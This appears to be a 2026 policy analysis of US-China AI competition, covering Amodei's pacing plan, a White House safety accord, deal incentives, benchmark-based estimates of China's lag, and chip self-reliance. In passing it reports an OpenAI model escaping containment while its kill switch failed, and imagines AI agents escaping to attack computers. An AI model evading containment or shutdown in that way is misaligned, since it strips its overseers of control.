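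Beijing is hostile to the plan but still pays attention to AI safety. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy at the firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety." Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks (the risks of losing control of AI) that American companies were "carefully preventing." Shultz objects that Amodei offered no evidence that people in China were unconcerned, and that American companies had repeatedly reported failures of control. The second objection is especially strong because Amodei had based his case for pacing partly on such a failure.

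Chinese AI companies were much less visible in this exchange than their government. Global Times focused its coverage on officials and researchers, not the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba. The executives may still have commented, but the coverage does not show whether they agree with Beijing. A lab that expects to catch up soon might oppose a limit on the pace of development, but one short of chips might welcome the chance to narrow the gap while the Americans slow down.

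### The summit, the hotline and the accord

Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in late September. Before the meeting, Triolo had said that any agreement on AI safety was "a long way" off because the two governments did not yet agree on basic matters such as which models to test and how. The White House did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a smaller measure that Amodei applauded in his November essay.

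A hotline is useful if a swarm of AI agents escapes and starts attacking computers in both countries. It also requires very little of either side, since a government can report an accident without slowing down or letting inspectors into its labs. If both countries use it honestly, each will have some evidence that the other shares bad news. That would help with a later agreement, but a government that reports its accidents could still hide a training run.

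The Star reported on October 2 that Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

By then he had secured an agreement among American companies instead. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks frontier companies for four layers of control:

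- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Amodei regards the accord as support for something like his embedded evaluators, though it is weaker than that. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Companies apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop its models. Six competitors agreed on how to supervise themselves, which is much easier than agreeing to slow down together.

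By the end of September, TechSpot had reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. OpenAI did not wait for China or a treaty, which partly contradicts an earlier prediction by Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, that "no company will actually slow down" because each wanted the others to do so. But an accident gives a company its own reasons to stop, and those may not last once it has fixed the fault.

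China was due to host the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen in November, giving the American and Chinese governments another chance to discuss AI. Whether or not they discussed pacing there, they had not settled the main problem by early December, when Amodei still gave a verifiable freeze as his condition for a pause.

### Whether a larger lead makes agreement easier

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how a larger American lead would affect the chances of a deal with China. Amodei's 2024 "entente" strategy rested on the hope that adversaries who had fallen far enough behind would eventually be better off giving up the competition. A lead also gives the United States room to negotiate. If China cheated on a deal, it would have to close the whole gap before gaining an advantage, and the United States would have more time to notice.

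In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling," which presumably means cutting off what Chinese labs need to keep up.

Beijing might refuse a deal that froze its gap with the United States if it thought it could catch up by racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values being level at 100 points and being six months behind at 60. If it is now six months behind, and racing gives it an even chance of catching up or staying six months behind, then racing is worth 80 on average, while the deal is worth 60.

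Suppose the United States then extends its lead to two years, and China's chance of catching up falls to 10 percent. Racing is now worth only 28 points to Beijing, but a deal that froze the new gap would be worth 20, so Beijing would refuse that deal too. The larger lead makes racing less attractive to China, as Amodei hopes, but it also makes the deal worse for China.

If Washington offered to freeze the gap at six months, and credibly threatened to stretch it to two years otherwise, Beijing would get 60 points by accepting and 28 by refusing, so it would do better to accept. In this example, export controls are more useful for reaching an agreement when Washington offers to hold them back than when it imposes them regardless of what China does.

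Fear of a disaster could also persuade Beijing to agree. If it believed that racing carried a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would leave it with nothing, and that a deal would remove that risk, racing from six months behind would be worth 56 points, slightly less than the freeze. Amodei told ChinaTalk that both countries had an incentive to keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger." The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident may be the kind of evidence he had in mind, but the Chinese government would have to find it as convincing as he does.

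The Cold War, which Amodei has compared to the AI competition, gives some support to both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, when the Americans were far ahead in warheads. That treaty did not limit the size of either arsenal, and the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. This suggests that a country in second place may accept shared safety rules more readily than a limit that keeps it in second place. Amodei's minimum proposal, an agreement that neither country will use AI to develop biological weapons, is a shared safety rule.

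A larger lead could even be dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that China might respond to an overwhelming American advantage by acting while it still could. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A threat of throttling carries the same risk, particularly if Beijing doubts that Washington would ever lift the restrictions. Chinese leaders have reason to doubt this, since American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times since 2022.

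A lead is therefore more useful as a substitute for an agreement than as a way of getting one. It would let American companies slow down for a while even if China refused to, as Amodei's limit allows. To get China to slow down as well, the United States would probably have to offer something China wants, most obviously access to chips. In November Amodei still favored seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls."

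## How Chinese executives describe the gap with American models

Amodei's plan to use the American lead for safety work depends on how large that lead is, and Chinese executives have given very different answers. In January 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be growing. In June a manager at Alibaba's cloud business said China was 100 days behind. Between those two statements, US government testers estimated that DeepSeek's best model trailed by about eight months. These people were not all measuring the same thing, and some had a commercial interest in the answer.

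### Three views at AGI-Next

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, two days after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong. Tang gave his warning in the middle of a talk mostly about Zhipu's progress. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said Chinese labs were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good." Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) quotes him more mildly, as saying the gap "may not have narrowed." Both versions have him denying that open-weight models had closed the gap, but only ChinaTalk's has him suggesting that it was growing.

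Tang was right to be wary of open-source success, because a Chinese lab can top a ranking of open-weight models without being compared with the best American models, which are mostly closed. Such rankings could lead people to underestimate the gap, but they aren't evidence that it is widening, and Tang gave no figures.

Later that day a moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, called this "a dangerous question," because speakers at such events are not supposed to be negative about everything. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 percent and added that this was "already very optimistic."

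Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China. He was also concerned that OpenAI and its American competitors put huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute for work it had already promised to deliver.

If total compute alone determined how good models were, Lin's estimate would put China further behind than any recent measurement shows. If training efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a tenth of the compute would be about 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth would be 3.3 years behind. Lin may have overestimated the American advantage, but total compute is also a poor guide to how much a lab can put into a single model. The American total includes chips that serve customers, and Chinese labs have also relied on rented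 chips and distillation.

Lin also saw some benefit in being poor. Rich labs waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, he said, while a poor lab has to make its algorithms and hardware work well together. He said he missed a chance to do this in 2021. Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether AI models would still be Transformers, the design behind today's language models, by the time it was ready. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The models were still Transformers, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

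Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was much more hopeful. He called the probability of a Chinese leader "quite high." Once someone discovers a method that works, he said, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often improve on it, as they had done with electric cars. But he named several obstacles:

- China has to make progress in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, if compute turns out to be the bottleneck.
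- Chinese AI companies need business customers who will pay for better models. American businesses are more willing to pay, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad.
- Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. They will work hard on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, because others have shown that it works. Fewer will try to give models long-term memory, because nobody knows whether they can.

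Yao considered the last of these the most important. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he also said that OpenAI was the company most likely to lead the next big change in how people build AI. That fits with his optimism about China if a company can lead the industry by perfecting others' discoveries. This seems to have happened with electric cars, but Yao said that whether China could lead a new approach might be the core issue.

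Tang acknowledged a research gap between the two countries, particularly in corporate labs, and put his hopes in younger researchers who were willing to take risks. He thought the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for creative work.

### Liang Wenfeng on imitation and originality

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already made a complaint about risk similar to Yao's in two interviews with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He gave both interviews before most people outside the industry had heard of him.

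In the first, in May 2023, Liang explained why he wanted to do research instead of copying ChatGPT. He said copying is cheap because a company can start from published papers and open code and needs only a few training runs. Research requires many experiments and comparisons, so it takes more compute and better people.

In the second, in July 2024, Liang said that people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that unless this changed, China would always be a follower. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, for a total of four times the compute for the same result. At Amodei's rate of improvement, a fourfold disadvantage equals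 one year of progress, which is at the lower end of the range Liang cited.

Liang's main worry is that a lab copying American advances will never lead, which an estimate in months cannot capture. If the lab copies every advance within six months, the gap looks stable and may even look good, but the lab will always be six months behind. To overtake the Americans, it would have to discover something before they do.

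Chinese executives disagree about what would make that more likely. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Lin's account of his overstretched team also suggests that a chip shortage leads to imitation, because research that may fail is the easiest work to cut. Yao put more weight on culture and experience. He said OpenAI had started on some of these problems in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, so part of the difference might disappear with time. If Yao is right, more chips would help Chinese labs follow more closely but might not make them more original.

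### Smaller estimates

Other executives have described a much narrower gap. In March 2025 Lee Kai-fu, who runs the Chinese startup 01.AI and once ran Google China, told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in areas such as infrastructure software, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). He gave much of the credit to DeepSeek's success with chips and algorithms.

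Chi Zhang, who managed Alibaba Cloud's business with the finance industry, gave the "100 days" figure in June 2026 at a technology summit that Hong Kong's stock exchange held in Shenzhen. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that he applied the figure to frontier models and said China still lagged in computing power. He thought China's greatest strength was in applications. The article, published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, does not explain how he made the estimate. Because Chi Zhang's job was to sell Alibaba's services, he had less reason than Lin to dwell on what Alibaba's models could not do.

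Moonshot AI was more careful when it released Kimi K3 in July. It wrote in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" with those two, a caveat MarketWatch quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

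Some press coverage dropped the caveat. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Moonshot, K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT 5.6 Sol, which contradicts the company's statement about overall performance. Moonshot said only two models were better than K3, and claimed that K3 consistently beat every other model it had tested.

### How testers calculate a gap in months

Saying that a Chinese model is eight months behind means that an American model released eight months earlier performs about equally well. Deciding what "equally well" means is hard when one model is better at mathematics and the other at hacking.

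The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models, published one solution in May 2026. CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

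p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing, and that chance rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

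CAISI converts the abilities into points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under this formula, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 percent chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

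### The same model at 100 days and at eight months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same score, so DeepSeek's scores are probably accurate. The two disagree largely because they chose different tests, as CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show.

| Field | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
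|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% |

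V4 Pro appears to match Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, which would put it at most two months behind, but it falls well short of Opus 4.6 on the last three tests, which would make the gap much larger.

It takes only a moderate change in the tests to get from eight months to 100 days. GPT-5 and V4 Pro both stood at about 800 points, and Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 with about 200 points more. The American models therefore gained roughly 33 points a month. To look 100 days behind instead of eight months, V4 Pro would have to gain about four and a half months' worth of progress, or roughly 150 points. That would raise its chance on a task it now solves half the time to about 70 percent. A set of tests that suited V4 Pro that much better would turn CAISI's estimate into Chi Zhang's. (He may have had another model in mind, or no calculation at all.)

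CAISI chose the better tests for judging general ability. Two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so developers have had less chance to train on the questions. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models, because a model that scores 97 percent has almost no room to improve. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and it might want to find a large American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

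In June, Zhipu described the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

Yao had warned about this at AGI-Next. He said that people in China put a lot of weight on leaderboards, and that Claude did not always rank highest on coding tests even though everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about benchmarks than other labs, but DeepSeek later chose tests that were favorable to V4 Pro.

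### What newer measurements show

CAISI's later estimate suggests that the gap narrowed in the spring of 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on June 16, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in hacking. Open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that required a long attack. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has argued for keeping the gap wide, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how fast it was closing.

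Experts disagreed more about how far Kimi K3 trailed American models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. He put the gap at a matter of weeks. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably six. He suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that Moonshot had run it at maximum effort, at which it usually used many more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tasks.

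K3 was clearly behind the best American models, at least in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, while K3 turned none. The institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months, but the results are hard to reconcile with a gap of a few weeks.

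By October the scores were closer. Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model. A DeepSeek model came second overall in Artificial Analysis's hacking tests.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3 percent on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the smallest gap on record. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, listed the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

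That 3 percent does not mean Chinese labs are nearly level, because the gap in months depends on when an American model first scored 81.1. The gap was about one month if that happened in August and about six if it happened in March. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst who did the calculation, cautioned that such rankings change. Neither October comparison includes later models.

The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months shrinks. Mowshowitz made this point about K3, writing that the months are "denser now." CAISI's figures give this some support. American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by May 1, scored another 261 points higher less than three months later. V4 Pro's eight-month gap therefore amounted to 460 points, whereas eight months at the earlier pace would have added only about 270. Three American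 models are not enough to establish a trend, but faster progress would explain how Tang could feel that the Americans were pulling away while the gap in months was stable or falling.

The size of the gap also depends on when someone measures it. If a Chinese model matches an American one that is four months old, and no better Chinese model appears for six months, the gap grows from four months to ten before it falls again. Longer waits between releases therefore widen the gap, and Chinese labs now expect them. Moonshot thinks its usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American labs had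 become better at blocking distillation, and the new rules on remote access could delay the model until 2027.

DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They thought the gap could grow to nine months if they could no longer distill those models at all. The report is secondhand, but the estimate is valuable because the researchers made it for internal use. It is close to the British figure for hacking, and its upper end matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

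### Why executives admit to being behind

The Chinese executives who estimated the gap in months gave smaller figures than independent testers did. Chi Zhang's 100 days, for example, is about half of what CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in the same month. This suggests that these executives were not exaggerating their weakness, although executives can have reasons to do so, because low expectations are easy to beat and their companies may want more chips.

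The more pessimistic speakers did not estimate the gap in months, so their claims are harder to check. But they were probably not trying to persuade the United States to relax its export controls on chips. An executive with that aim would do better to say that the controls had failed. Lin instead named compute as the bottleneck, which supports one of the main premises of Anthropic's case for keeping the controls. He was also speaking in Chinese, to an audience in Beijing.

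Some people at AGI-Next wanted more resources from inside China. Tang asked for government help, and Li then closed the panel by calling for more money and compute for the country's AI industry, so that young researchers could have chips to work with for three to five years. Lin's complaint that delivery work used up his chips may have been partly aimed at his employer, Alibaba, which decides how to divide its compute between customers and research. These appeals for resources don't make the shortage less real.

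Tang's warning is the most believable because it could have hurt him. He had helped build a company whose reputation rested on open models, and two days after its shares began trading, he told an audience that success with such models was misleading. The warning also suited his plans, since he then said that Zhipu would work on new model designs in 2026. Investors were not put off for long. According to CAISI, Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion by mid-July.

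Moonshot could gain trust by admitting that K3 trailed two American models, and it had little to lose, because customers could try all three and would have noticed the gap anyway.

At a company event on December 6, 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He promised a stronger version soon, Chi and Xu (2026) report in the Global Times article *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. He said his team had responded to the shortage by redesigning the whole system, and that this had made the model 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier.

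A low score for this model makes the next one look better, and a shortage of chips makes the engineering look more impressive. Yan may still have been right about M4, but he was grading his own model, apparently without comparing it to an American one, so his score of 50 points can't be used to estimate the gap with American models in months.

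## How Chinese executives talk about self-reliance and catching up

Yan Junjie blamed M4's low score on a shortage of computing power. Chinese companies could remedy that shortage by buying more American chips or by getting more out of Chinese ones. Beijing prefers the second option and has its own terms for it. Executives use the same terms, but what they want depends largely on whether they sell chips or buy them.

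### The vocabulary

| Phrase | Literal meaning | What speakers mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| 自立自强 | stand on one's own, make oneself strong | The general policy of self-reliance, above all in science and technology |
| 自主可控 | autonomous and controllable | Technology that no foreign government can cut off or tamper with |
| 国产替代 | domestic-made substitution | Replacing an imported product with a Chinese one |
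| 信创 (xinchuang) | short for "information technology application innovation" | A program to replace foreign computers and software in government and state-linked organizations |
| 卡脖子 | grip the neck | Putting pressure on China by controlling something it needs |
| 追赶 | chase and catch up | Closing the gap with a leader |
| 赶超 | catch up and overtake | Passing the leader |

Talk of catching up starts to become race language when a speaker moves from 追赶 to 赶超.

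Chinese commentators freely use policy phrases about self-reliance. After the US government allowed sales of H200 chips to China in December 2025, the technology outlet DeepTech wrote that China's AI industry was already on a path of "autonomy and control" and that a few approved chips would not reverse it, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*.

Executives are often more practical. Eric Xu, Huawei's deputy chairman, said the company would meet demand for computing with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland," according to TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*. He acknowledged the limits on Chinese chipmaking but did not say who had imposed them.

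Brief remarks about domestic chips can also move stock prices. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese chip stocks soared in August 2025 after DeepSeek mentioned that it had designed a number format for "next-generation domestic chips." Executives therefore have a reason to talk about self-reliance even if their engineers would rather use Nvidia chips.

### Huawei's argument that China can cope

The US barred Huawei from buying advanced components in 2019, according to Fortune (2025), so the company has dealt with sanctions longer than most. Its founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, explained his approach to them in an interview that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, put on its front page on June 10, 2025. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) provides an annotated translation.

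Ren began by saying that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei made up for this by using "mathematics to compensate for physics," meaning better algorithms on weaker hardware, and "non-Moore's to compensate for Moore's." The second phrase refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A company that cannot make smaller transistors has to improve performance in other ways, such as stacking chips or clustering them, which means linking many chips to work on one job.

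He was less worried about software. He said nobody could "grip it by the neck" (卡不住脖子) because it consists of symbols, code and algorithms. He thought the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent.

Ren spent much of the interview on basic research, without which, he said, "we'll never catch up with the U.S." He said Huawei spends about 180 billion yuan a year on research and development and puts a third of it into basic research, without performance targets. He argued that China pays for such research either way, because the price of an imported product includes the foreign company's research costs.

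Later in the interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips because stacking and clustering gave results that matched the state of the art. Schneider points out that this seems inconsistent with Ren's earlier statement about being behind. Both statements can be true if the earlier one was about single chips and the later one was about clusters. Four chips with good enough connections between them can do roughly the work of one chip that is four times as fast.

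Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House, accepts this part of the argument. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said that he and his colleagues in government had always assumed Huawei could link its chips without losing performance. He objects that Huawei cannot make enough chips. In autumn 2025, when he spoke, Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's. The two companies' published plans implied that Nvidia's would be 26 times as powerful by late 2027. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match their total computing power. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2026.

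McGuire admits that his calculation simplifies by treating every chip as its maker's best, but correcting for this would not close a gap of that size. Huawei only has to supply China, not match Nvidia's worldwide sales, and this is a better defense of Ren, but Huawei is far from meeting even China's demand. Wu Zihao, who runs the Chinese company Ronghe Semiconductor, estimated in December 2025 that Chinese cloud providers needed at least 4 million AI chips. He put Huawei's shipments at between 500,000 and 1 million and said no other Chinese company had reached 100,000.

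Ren's modesty could also be tactical. Schneider thinks Huawei and the Chinese government have a strong incentive to play down what Chinese chipmakers can do, so that Washington will see less danger in relaxing its controls on chipmaking supplies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had the opposite incentive because he wanted permission to sell in China. He said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, and in 2025 he praised Huawei's chips more highly than Ren did. Judging by McGuire's figures, even Ren's "one generation" seems to understate how far behind Huawei was.

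### The companies that want American chips

Companies that train models and rent out computing power have a more immediate problem. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese hyperscaler (a company that runs enormous data centers) who said that supplying export-controlled American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The executive also dismissed the concern that importing them would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

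Both remarks suit Anthropic, since the first supports its claim that chips are the bottleneck and the second undermines Nvidia's claim that chip sales make China dependent. But people at other Chinese cloud companies told the business magazine Caixin much the same thing in December 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* One said that domestic chips performed only about as well as the H20, and that cloud companies had been willing to pay extra even for that. He called the H200 "undoubtedly the best option" commercially. Another said that domestic chips could handle some inference, the work of running a finished model, but that China was short of compute for training.

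The first of them expected companies to buy both Nvidia and Chinese chips and catch up gradually, rather than choose between Nvidia and self-reliance. He rejected the idea that Chinese customers would get locked in to Nvidia, pointing out that China once imported all its computers and now makes its own.

Wu was more worried. He thought renewed Nvidia sales would do Chinese chipmakers little harm at first because they were so small. The chipmaker Cambricon expected to ship 150,000 chips in 2026, less than 4 percent of the 4 million that cloud providers needed. But he feared that dependence on Nvidia's software might eventually become irreversible. Wu runs a semiconductor company and the other man buys chips, so neither is neutral. The comparison with computers is weak because China took decades to replace imported computers, while AI companies are planning for the next year or two.

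Xiang Ligang, the commentator who later attacked Amodei's slowdown plan, denied that there was a shortage. He said some Chinese computing centers were underused after companies stopped buying the H20. That may be true of particular centers, but it does not contradict the cloud companies, because a center full of weak chips is not much use for training a large model.

### Whether the January warnings were aimed at Beijing

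The speakers at AGI-Next gave their pessimistic estimates of China's chances a month after Washington offered the H200 chip, while Beijing was still deciding whether to accept it. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that one China technology analyst thought the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let the chips in.

Lobbying for H200 imports may explain what Lin Junyang said, but it doesn't explain what the whole panel said. Lin, who blamed the shortage of compute most directly, worked for Alibaba, and in December two government bodies had summoned Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many H200s they needed. Yao Shunyu worried more about the reluctance to take risks than about chips, and Tang Jie's warning about open models had nothing to do with imports.

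If it was a plea, it had limited success. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Beijing authorized Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s in early 2026 while considering a rule that would tie each order to purchases of domestic chips. Few of the H200s arrived, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) did not report an easing until August.

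Caution on this scale means forgoing a lot of computing power. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. By that estimate, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had more computing power than China could produce in two years at that rate.

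Beijing's reason is that Washington can take back whatever it allows, as it did with the H20 chip in April 2025. Access to American models has also proved unreliable. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Mythos and Fable worldwide in June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export controls. An executive who needs chips this year can accept the risk of losing access more easily than a government planning for the next decade.

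### Models trained on Chinese chips

To replace Nvidia's chips, Chinese ones would have to handle pretraining, which takes the most computing power, as well as inference and post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. In June 2026 Chinese companies were already using domestic chips widely for inference, but nobody was known to have pretrained one of China's top models on them, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

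By December there were several examples of training, which Chi and Xu collected for Global Times:

- Meituan, best known for food delivery, finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips.
- ByteDance's research division pretrained its Seed-OSS series of open models on domestic chips.
- China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, using Huawei's own software framework. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them at a time.

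China Telecom was confident enough in its system to livestream the training of a model for three days in late November, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei had adjusted the model's design to suit the chips, which are better at some kinds of calculation than others, and raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent.

These examples show that companies can train large models without Nvidia chips. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because the report gives no test scores for any of the three models. The clusters are also small by American standards. McGuire said that 600,000 chips would not fill Colossus 2, the data center Elon Musk was building in 2025, and Meituan's cluster has 50,000.

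The evidence on inference is better. On December 1 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with data from its live service. At off-peak prices, one chip brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) of revenue an hour. The report does not include the chip's running costs, so the profit is unknown, but the revenue suggests that a company can serve paying customers on Huawei's hardware. MiniMax has also adapted M4 for Chinese chips, but Yan still complained about a lack of compute, so those chips have evidently not ended the shortage.

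### What companies ask of Beijing

Asked what private companies needed from the state, Ren named the rule of law, open markets and officials who follow their own regulations. He also wanted the country to be patient with basic research. These requests are modest, but Huawei already sells many chips to the state. It won 60 percent of the orders for AI chips in government-led computing centers in 2024, according to a commentary that ChinaTalk translated. Another Chinese chipmaker, Moore Threads, got 42 percent of its revenue from such centers. Wu said Nvidia can't sell to the xinchuang market at all. Wang and Delach put Beijing's subsidies for chipmaking at up to $70 billion.

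Model developers want permission to import chips, and at AGI-Next they also asked for time, money and compute for young researchers. The developers have less private capital than their American rivals, so the stock market matters to them too.

American companies ask Washington for some of the same help. OpenAI wanted loan guarantees for buying American-made chips, which would support chip sales much as Chinese procurement does. But OpenAI published its requests, and American executives defended theirs in Senate hearings. In the H200 case, Chinese officials called the companies in to ask about demand and planned to deliver the decision through "window guidance," a regulator's unpublished, informal instructions. As a result, there is much better evidence of what Chinese companies receive from the state than of what they ask for.

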